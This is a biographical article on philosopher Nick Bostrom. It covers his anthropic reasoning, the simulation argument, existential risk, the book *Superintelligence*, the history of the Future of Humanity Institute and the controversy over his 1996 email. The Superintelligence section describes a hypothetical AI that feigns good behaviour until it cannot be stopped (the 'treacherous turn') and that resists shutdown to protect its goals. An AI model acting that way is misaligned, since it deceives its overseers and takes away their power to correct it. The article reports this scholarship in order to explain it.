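# Nick Bostrom: career and work from the LSE doctorate to the Future of Humanity Institute and after

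## Studies and first papers, 1992 to 2005

Nick Bostrom (born Niklas Boström in Helsingborg, Sweden, in 1973) is a philosopher who works on the long-term future of humanity, the risks that could cut it short, and the moral standing of artificial minds. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, and he now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded.

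According to the dates in his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom took a BA in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence at the University of Gothenburg between 1992 and 1994. He then took an MA in philosophy and physics at Stockholm from 1994 to 1996, where he worked on W. V. Quine, the American philosopher who held that the facts about how people speak never settle a single correct translation. In 1996 he moved to King's College London, where he studied astrophysics and general relativity and wrote an MSc thesis in computational neuroscience, the mathematical modelling of how brains process information. He did his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000. He also tried stand-up comedy on the London circuit.

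### The doctoral thesis

Bostrom wrote his doctorate on observation selection effects, which are biases that arise because we can gather evidence only where an observer exists to have it. Colin Howson and Craig Callender supervised the work, and the examiners, Elliott Sober and Peter Milne, approved it on 3 July 2000. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) introduces the idea with the example of a fishing net that cannot catch fish shorter than 20 centimetres. Someone who catches a hundred fish with it, all 20 centimetres or longer, has learned nothing about whether the lake holds smaller ones.

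Our own existence can filter evidence in the same way. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but that is not evidence that it evolves on most Earth-like planets, because all thinking creatures, however rare, will find that it evolved on their own planet. Even a telepathic survey of every alien in the cosmos would not help, because they would all report the same thing.

Cosmology raises a harder problem. In a large enough universe, random processes such as the radiation from black holes will occasionally produce a freak observer with false measurements of the physical constants. A theory of such a universe implies that almost any observation will be made by someone, so no observation seems to count against it. Bostrom answered with the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in a suitable group, which he called the reference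 class. If one theory implies that most observers measure the constants as we do, and another implies that only a deluded few do, our measurements then favour the first.

He defended the rule with thought experiments. In one, a hundred people sit in a hundred cells, ninety with blue outer walls and ten with red, and everyone knows this. A prisoner who knows nothing else should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. If all hundred bet that way, ninety win. Bostrom added that 90% is the only shared degree of belief that protects the prisoners, as a group, from a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. The prisoners' ignorance is enough to justify this reasoning, however they came to be in their cells.

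The same rule leads to the doomsday argument, on which our early place in the order of human births makes early human extinction more probable than we thought. The physicist Brandon Carter found the argument first, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print. Bostrom illustrated Leslie's version with two hypotheses: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the like gives the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. Someone alive at the start of this century has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. Under the SSA, the chance of having any particular rank, given a total of N humans, is 1/N, and that chance is a thousand times greater if the total is 200 billion. Bayes' rule weights each prior probability by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales:

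P(200 billion | rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The argument raises a 5% chance of early doom to 98% and a 50% chance to 99.9%. It multiplies the odds and does not set a date, so a very confident optimist can stay fairly confident, because a prior of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand.

Bostrom thought the published objections to this reasoning failed, and he defended it in "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking", published in the journal *Mind* in 1999. The Self-Indication Assumption does block the argument arithmetically. Under this assumption, your own existence is evidence that many observers exist. A hypothesis with a thousand times as many people therefore gains a thousandfold advantage, which the information about birth rank exactly cancels. Bostrom rejected the assumption because he found its consequences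 too implausible. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which grew out of his thesis, he imagined a presumptuous philosopher who tells physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between two cosmological theories. The philosopher is already practically certain of one theory because it contains a trillion times as many observers.

Bostrom moved away from the plain SSA because of a set of cases he found even stranger than the doomsday argument. In one, Adam and Eve, the first two humans, firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. A child would lead to billions of descendants, and being one of the first two people among billions would be extraordinarily improbable. Under the SSA, Adam should therefore expect a deer. Bostrom argued at length that Adam gains no magical power over deer, but he still found the conclusion "remarkable and strongly counterintuitive".

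His repair was to sample observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's experience, instead of whole observers. He also allowed the reference class of one moment to leave out other moments. In his model case, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person. If the coin falls heads, God creates a second person an hour later. The experiment ends after two hours in either case. If each hour of each life counts as one moment, heads produces three moments and tails produces two. If all of them belong to one class, the chance of finding yourself at the first-hour moment is 1/3 given heads and 1/2 given tails. A person in the first hour should then put the probability of tails at 3/5, although the coin is fair. As in the doomsday argument, belief shifts towards the outcome with fewer people. If the first-hour moments form a class of their own, the probability stays at 1/2.

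Narrowing the class too far brings back the problem of the freak observers. If the class held only moments that feel exactly like one's own, every theory of a big universe that contains at least one such moment would fit the evidence equally well. Bostrom concluded that the right class lies somewhere between this minimal one and the class of all observer-moments, and he left its exact definition to later work. He acknowledged that he separated early moments from late ones mainly to avoid the paradoxes, so someone with independent grounds for a wide reference class can still accept the doomsday argument. On his website Bostrom calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

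Robert Nozick, the Harvard political philosopher, selected the thesis for Routledge's series Outstanding Dissertations, which is how *Anthropic Bias* came to appear there.

### Transhumanism, Yale and Oxford

While working on his doctorate, Bostrom helped organise the transhumanist movement, which holds that people should be free to use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, in the 1990s. An email he sent the group in 1996 would damage him decades later. He founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1997, according to his CV, or in 1998, according to Ough and *Nick Bostrom*, a biographical page on the website Edge. The Edge page, which dates from his years as an institute director, gives the membership as about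 4,400. Bostrom also wrote the movement's *Transhumanist FAQ*, and about a hundred people contributed to the 2003 version. He now says on his website that it "feels like from another era".

Bostrom's first academic post was as a lecturer in the philosophy of science at Yale. He announced his move from London on 14 September 2000 in *Nick has emigrated* (2000), a message to an online list, and said he hoped for plenty of research time. He also named a new contact person for transhumanists in Britain. He stayed at Yale until 2002, and in his last year there he added a course on the ethics and policy of new technologies.

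He then went to Oxford on a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship, which he held when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His CV gives 2003 as the start of the fellowship, while some other biographies give 2002. The British Academy's *Postdoctoral Fellowship Awards 2002* (2002) confirms that the award was made in 2002 but gives no starting date, so he may have taken it up the following year. His CV lists his earliest Oxford teaching under 2003, which is consistent with this. The fellowship funded a continuation of his thesis, a project called "A Bayesian Theory of Observation Selection Effects". The papers that made him widely known in these years were mostly about other subjects.

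### Simulation, extinction and superintelligence

The closest to the thesis is "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. It concerns "posthuman" civilisations, ones with technology far beyond ours, and the possibility that they run ancestor-simulations: computer models of their own past, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true:

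- Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage.
- Posthuman civilisations almost never run a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

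f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Even if only one civilisation in a thousand survives, and only one survivor in a thousand is interested in running simulations, the product of f_P, f_I and N is 1,000 if each of those runs a billion. f_sim is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. With only a hundred simulations each, the product drops to 0.0001 and nearly everyone is real. The argument therefore depends on N being enormous, which Bostrom supported with estimates of what future computers could do. He calculated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. If N is that large, the fraction of simulated people can stay low only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero.

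Bostrom thought that our evidence does not clearly favour any one of the three possibilities, so he did not conclude that we live in a simulation. He argued, awkwardly for his own movement, that transhumanists who expect our descendants to run ancestor-simulations should believe that they are simulated themselves.

Bostrom then moves from a fraction of people to a degree of belief. He says that if you learn that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing indicates which kind you are, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He considered this indifference principle much weaker than what the doomsday argument needs, because it asks you to be indifferent only among people whose situation you cannot tell apart from your own. The philosopher Brian Weatherson criticized this step in "Are You a Sim?", published in the same journal later in 2003. He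 distinguished four readings of the principle and argued that none supports the conclusion: two are false, one does not entail it, and one entails it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to accept. Part of his case rests on externalism about evidence, the view that your evidence depends on the world around you as well as on how things seem from inside. On this view, a human who sees a tree has evidence about a real tree that a simulated person with an identical inner life lacks, so there is no basis for indifference between their situations.

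In his 2005 reply, Bostrom distinguished his argument from the sceptical puzzle of the brain in a vat. The sceptic starts from nothing and demands proof that the outside world exists, while Bostrom starts from what we already believe about the world, including what computers could one day do, and claims that this gives us an empirical reason to accept one of the three alternatives. This makes externalism somewhat harder to defend, because the externalist would have to stay confident of being human even after learning that almost everyone with such experiences is simulated. But it does not show that externalism is wrong. A reader who accepts Weatherson's account of evidence can grant every number in the formula and still reject the argument's last step. In 2011 Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki published a patch to the formula for the case in which civilisations that run simulations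 have much smaller early populations than those that do not.

Bostrom had already written about extinction, one of the three alternatives, in "Existential Risks", published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore covers some futures in which people survive. He sorted the disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humanity lives on but can never develop further. In "shrieks", some posthuman condition arrives but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything we value.

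Bostrom argued that our usual ways of handling danger fail for existential disasters. People learned about bears, poisonous plants and reactor accidents by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Safety from such disasters is also a global public good. Any one country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit, and future generations, who would benefit most, cannot pay at all, so we should expect too little of it to be provided. Bostrom put the total probability of existential disaster at no less than 25%, which he labelled a personal judgement and did not derive in the paper. As a rule of thumb for action, he proposed "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome without existential disaster.

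"Astronomical Waste", published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003, gave the ethical argument for that rule. Bostrom seems at first to argue for haste, describing suns lighting empty rooms and usable energy vanishing into black holes, resources that an advanced civilisation could have turned into worthwhile lives. He then estimates the loss. Our local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10^13 stars. If the energy of each could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and a human mind needs about 10^17, the supercluster could support some 10^38 simulated lives at a time, and each century of delay in settling it would forgo about that many. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he gives a lower figure of ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10^23 in all.

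Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who counts every possible happy life, should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, even though the lives lost through delay seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can influence last years or decades, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number of possible lives hardly affects this comparison, because it multiplies both sides.

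The ranking depends on whose lives count. If only people who already exist matter, and not the unborn trillions, a delay of a few decades becomes serious, because many people now alive would die before technology could extend their lives. Bostrom discussed this view in the paper and accepted that it restores much of the importance of speed.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and he thought it raised questions of both safety and speed. He had asked "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in a 1998 paper, and "Existential Risks" lists a superintelligence with badly chosen goals among its bangs. "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) argues that such a machine could become extremely powerful and need not share any human motive, so a great deal would depend on the goals its makers gave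 it. In its now famous example, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The harm comes from the machine's skill at pursuing a goal that nobody thought through, rather than from malice or stupidity.

He proposed making friendliness to humans the machine's highest goal from the start. He argued that this goal would then tend to protect itself, because an agent that cares about people has no reason to turn itself into one that does not, just as someone who set out to become your enemy would not have been your friend. The argument concerns how a good goal might last once a machine has it, and the paper barely covers how to specify friendliness or how to get it into a machine.

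Bostrom also saw a reason to hurry. A friendly superintelligence could help remove other existential risks, such as those from advanced nanotechnology, so he thought it better for superintelligence to arrive first, provided that its builders took care over its motives. On his website he now describes the 2003 paper as "some cursory notes; not very in-depth".

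## The Future of Humanity Institute and Superintelligence, 2005 to 2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began in 2005 as a three-year project at Oxford. James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology, funded it through the new Oxford school that bore his name. Martin expected a "make or break century", and FHI's role within the school was to look furthest ahead. The fullest account of how FHI worked is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, who spent most of his career there and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

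On its first website the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In practice its researchers looked for neglected questions that mattered greatly for the long-term future and on which they had some idea how to make progress. They tended to move on from a subject once enough people elsewhere were working on it.

Contracts ran for two or three years because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg guesses that about 30% of the people hired got an extension. The institute held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for arguing about ideas, often at a whiteboard, in rooms named after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who each helped avert a nuclear war. Sandberg thinks this looseness suited a small group but not a larger one.

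FHI stayed small for years, with only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as philosophy. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that some of this work did more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's mission. Bostrom says he was promoted to professor in 2008.

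### From enhancement to catastrophe

FHI worked first on human enhancement, partly because funding was available. From 2006 to 2008, FHI and its neighbour, Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied ways to improve memory and thinking as part of ENHANCE, a project funded by the European Union.

In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published the reversal test in the journal *Ethics*. The test is for people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one. Unless they have a reason to believe that, we should suspect a bias towards the status quo.

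In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg proposed asking of any enhancement why evolution had not already produced it. If nobody can answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden cost. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a danger to people who often went hungry, but is much less dangerous to people with plenty of food.

By about 2010 the institute had largely stopped working on enhancement. The debate had settled into fixed positions, and the researchers expected the technology to matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes or artificial intelligence.

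Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. The book covers any disaster that does serious damage worldwide, including but not limited to existential risks. They put the threshold roughly between ten thousand deaths, which they considered too few, and ten million, which they considered enough. FHI held a conference on the same theme that year, and AI was one of several topics. Sandberg regards the book and the conference as the start of an academic community.

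Some of this research continued Bostrom's thesis on observation selection effects. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is not good evidence that planet-destroying events are rare, because every observer will find a record of survival, however dangerous the universe is. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem in a 2005 paper in *Nature* by using the Earth's date of formation. If such events were frequent, few regions of space would stay intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. They used the Earth's rather late formation to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such events strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

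Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg later raised a problem for any very small estimate of risk. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet. The chance that the calculation contains a mistake is far greater than one in a billion, so most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. They applied this reasoning to the published safety studies of accelerators and found them somewhat flawed.

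### The chapter that became a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, with chapters on biotechnology, nanotechnology and other dangers. The chapter on AI kept growing while the others came to seem less compelling. According to Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Bostrom eventually pasted the AI chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014).

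The institute turned towards AI with him. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk at the institute's first conference on AI, in January 2011, and an early manuscript of the book circulated among the participants.

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who search for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, but put off working out how to tame an owl. Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation (copying a brain's working structure into software) and the biological enhancement of people, but he concentrates on AI. He argues from several claims that it could be dangerous.

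The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill doesn't determine what the ends are, so we cannot count on a very capable machine to see that its goal is foolish and drop it, and even a machine that understood human morality perfectly could have no motive to follow it.

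The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that most final goals, however different, give an agent reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate fewer if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it gets better hardware and more energy. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and gather resources, even though nobody designed it to seek survival or power.

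The third claim concerns speed. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion". His passage appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article on the book. Bostrom gave the idea a simple form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

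Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human programmers. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still, until some physical limit stops it. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, progress is steady. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Bostrom thought that an explosive takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that it could give a single machine, or the project that built it, a decisive lead over everyone else.

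Given these claims, a badly chosen goal becomes catastrophic. Bostrom returns to his paperclip maker from 2003 and also describes a machine whose goal is to make people smile. While the machine is weak, it does amusing or useful things. Once it is powerful enough, it finds that electrodes in people's facial muscles work better. It understands the instruction and may well know that its makers meant something else, but its goal is to produce smiles, and that goal doesn't include what they intended.

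Testing might not reveal the problem in time. A weak machine with a bad goal does best by behaving well, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or alter it. It can pursue that goal openly once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". Because it is possible, years of good behaviour are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Much of the second half of the book is about how to give a machine a good goal, which the 2003 paper had barely touched on. Bostrom discusses ways of limiting what a machine can do, such as isolating it or installing tripwires that shut it down, but he did not expect them to hold a superintelligence forever, so it would eventually need the right goals. One proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to have it pursue what we would want if we knew more and thought more clearly. *The Singularity Could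 Destroy Us All*, a review in Pacific Standard, argues that this is circular because we would have to rely on the superintelligence to tell us that it had worked out our wishes correctly, and suggests that some readers might call that cheating.

### Reception and objections

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made a similar case in an article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) presents as an echo of Bostrom's arguments. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that had worked on the same problem for years.)

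Few of the book's main ideas were wholly new. Good had written about the intelligence explosion half a century earlier, and the researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most goals would lead an AI to protect itself. Khatchadourian judged that Bostrom's contribution was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas". In an academic review, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found faults in the book but thought it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. Bostrom wrote that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he did not know which.

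Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that the threat lay beyond the foreseeable horizon.

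Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument depended on how much was at stake and how long it might take to learn to control a superintelligent machine, and had never depended on such a machine being close. Etzioni's figures are consistent with this, since three quarters of his respondents expected superintelligence eventually. In an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, the median respondent had given even odds of human-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050.

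In 2015 the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the scenario to an urban legend. He granted it some plausibility in principle but thought it distracted people from the nearer danger of handing authority to machines that understand very little. That danger is real, but it gives no reason to dismiss Bostrom's, because people who delegate too readily to incompetent machines will probably delegate to competent ones too.

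AI progress has made the 2010s view that superintelligence was "too far away" hard to defend. In August 2026, the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a call from more than 1,000 AI company employees for the option of a slowdown.

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an objection that does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution made them so, and that machines have no such history. Russell answered that no such history is needed, because a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone has switched it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and it answers the point about evolution. LeCun replied that engineers would build in safeguards and correct mistakes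 along the way, as they do with other technology. The dispute then depends on whether engineers would notice the mistakes while they could still correct them, which they might not if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn.

Bostrom's honours in these years reflect the change in his subject. *Foreign Policy* magazine put him on its list of 100 Global Thinkers in November 2009, as Jamais Cascio noted in *List of “Top 100 Global Thinkers” includes two from IEET* (2009). The Oxford Martin School reported that the magazine cited him for "accepting no limits on human potential". The magazine listed him again in 2015, this time for his warnings about advanced AI, according to the school's *Nick Bostrom named in Foreign Policy's Global Thinkers list* (2015).

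The British magazine *Prospect* included Bostrom in its World Thinkers list for 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that spring that he was one of 50 candidates in an online vote. He finished 15th, according to *Nick Bostrom ranked 15th in Prospect Magazine’s top world thinkers* (2014), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded. By Bostrom's account, he was the youngest of the top 15 and the highest-ranked analytic philosopher. An online vote measures popularity among those who choose to vote, so the ranking is better evidence of his fame than of the standing of his work.

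### Money, staff and offshoots

FHI's income rose sharply after *Superintelligence*. Until 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Martin School, with the rest split between private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all rely on the same few models of catastrophe might all be wrong at once. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a strong interest in existential risk, then became the largest funder. These are the main grants, from the lists that Sandberg and Bostrom give:

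| Funder | Period or year of award | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Martin, through the Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, for research on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| European Research Council | 2015–2020 | £1.5m |
| Leverhulme Trust | 2016–2026 | £2.0m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

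Bostrom's CV lists the last of these at £13.2m. Sandberg describes the donation behind it as the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had received up to then, though FHI never spent a large part of it.

The staff grew to about 40 just before the pandemic. The institute set up a team on biological risks, and in 2018 it began a programme that gave young researchers two years to get started in the field. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and become its first executive director. By the end of 2015, FHI and the Cambridge centre were recruiting for a joint centre on AI strategy, according to a newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had given grants to FHI's researchers.

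FHI's most successful offshoot worked on AI governance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can gain speed by cutting back on safety. In their model, more teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Better information can too, because a team that knows exactly how close its rivals are may take more risks than one that has to guess. Dafoe joined in 2017 to lead a Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions.

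### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In 2016 Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it on their own. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and publishing it would be a mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though all ten mean well. Bostrom and his co-authors concluded that someone in this position should give weight to the fact that others have held back.

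"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) extends the worry to technology in general and drops the assumption that everyone means well. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such materials from everyone, and if one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, there would have been thousands of such people worldwide.

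Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon. Bostrom did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He argued that if it is, and humanity cannot stop inventing, safety might require very effective policing and global governance, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone.

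Bostrom acknowledged in the paper that a world authority able to watch everyone could become a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Such a tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under his own definition, because it could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Whether to build such a system therefore depends on which catastrophe is more likely, and the hypothesis does not establish this.

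## The hiring freeze, the 1996 email and the closure of the institute, 2020 to 2024

At the start of 2020 FHI was at its largest. Toby Ord was about to publish *The Precipice*, a book for general readers on existential risk, and the institute's biological risks team was already warning colleagues that a new coronavirus might force them to work from home. Later that year Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which administered the institute, stopped it from hiring or raising money. FHI shrank over the next three years and closed on 16 April 2024.

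The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement gives only the year of the freeze, 2020, while Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), places it late that year. Most public information about the freeze comes from FHI's side. Every former employee Ough spoke to believed that the Faculty meant to throttle the institute. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued about the closure.

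### The freeze and the departures

FHI's staff had complained about Oxford's procedures for years. One administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, it took that much work to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Some delays had consequences outside the institute. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

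The freeze also made it harder for FHI to use the money it already had. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced the big Open Philanthropy grant as "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. FHI could not use those further funds as intended if it could not recruit. Sandberg blames the unspent money first on the Faculty's shortage of administrators to handle hiring and then on the freeze. Because FHI's contracts were short, the institute would shrink without new recruits even if Oxford dismissed nobody.

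The Governance of AI team left in 2021. That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. He sent his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with the staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put too little effort into communicating with staff, and gave his own research priority over relations with the university, which had hurt the institute. Somebody passed the letter to the Faculty, against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it had set FHI back about a year in its dealings with the administration.

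FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff said Oxford reacted badly to this.

Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. The freeze was occasionally relaxed after negotiation, but seminars were becoming rarer, and Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, said it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

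After the worst of the pandemic, the remaining staff worked in Trajan House, an office they shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism, which Ord helped found, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to work on humanity's long-term future, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled repeatedly to his base in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that autumn and was found to have defrauded its customers, which damaged the reputations of people associated with him.

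### The 1996 email

Early in 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was about to publish an old email of his. Émile P. Torres, a critic and former supporter of longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority), had found it in the archives of the Extropians, the transhumanist mailing list. Bostrom decided to publish it himself, with an apology dated 9 January. Ough says that Sandberg posted the document on Twitter that day, while *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the date as 11 January.

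Bostrom was a 23-year-old student in London when he wrote the email, in a discussion of offensive styles of communication. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* (2023), a report in Oxford's student newspaper, quotes it at length. Bostrom wrote that he had always liked "uncompromisingly objective" language, and that the more repugnant a correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was a sentence asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, citing what he had read about average IQ, but allowed that he might have the facts wrong. He denied disliking Black people or wanting them treated badly. He said most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he paraphrased with a racial slur. He concluded that people on the email list might enjoy such bluntness, but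 that it worked less well on outsiders and could do the speaker some personal damage.

In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the message and that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now". He called the slur repulsive and said that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending the email. He wrote that he believes unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to others, saying it was outside his expertise.

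Many readers found the apology inadequate. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* (2023) noted that he had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ. A member who shared the apology on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023), thought it read as though Bostrom might still hold the view to some degree. Others objected to its tone. One forum commenter called it defensive because Bostrom dwelt on the age of the email, the low standard of the mailing list and his fear of a smear campaign.

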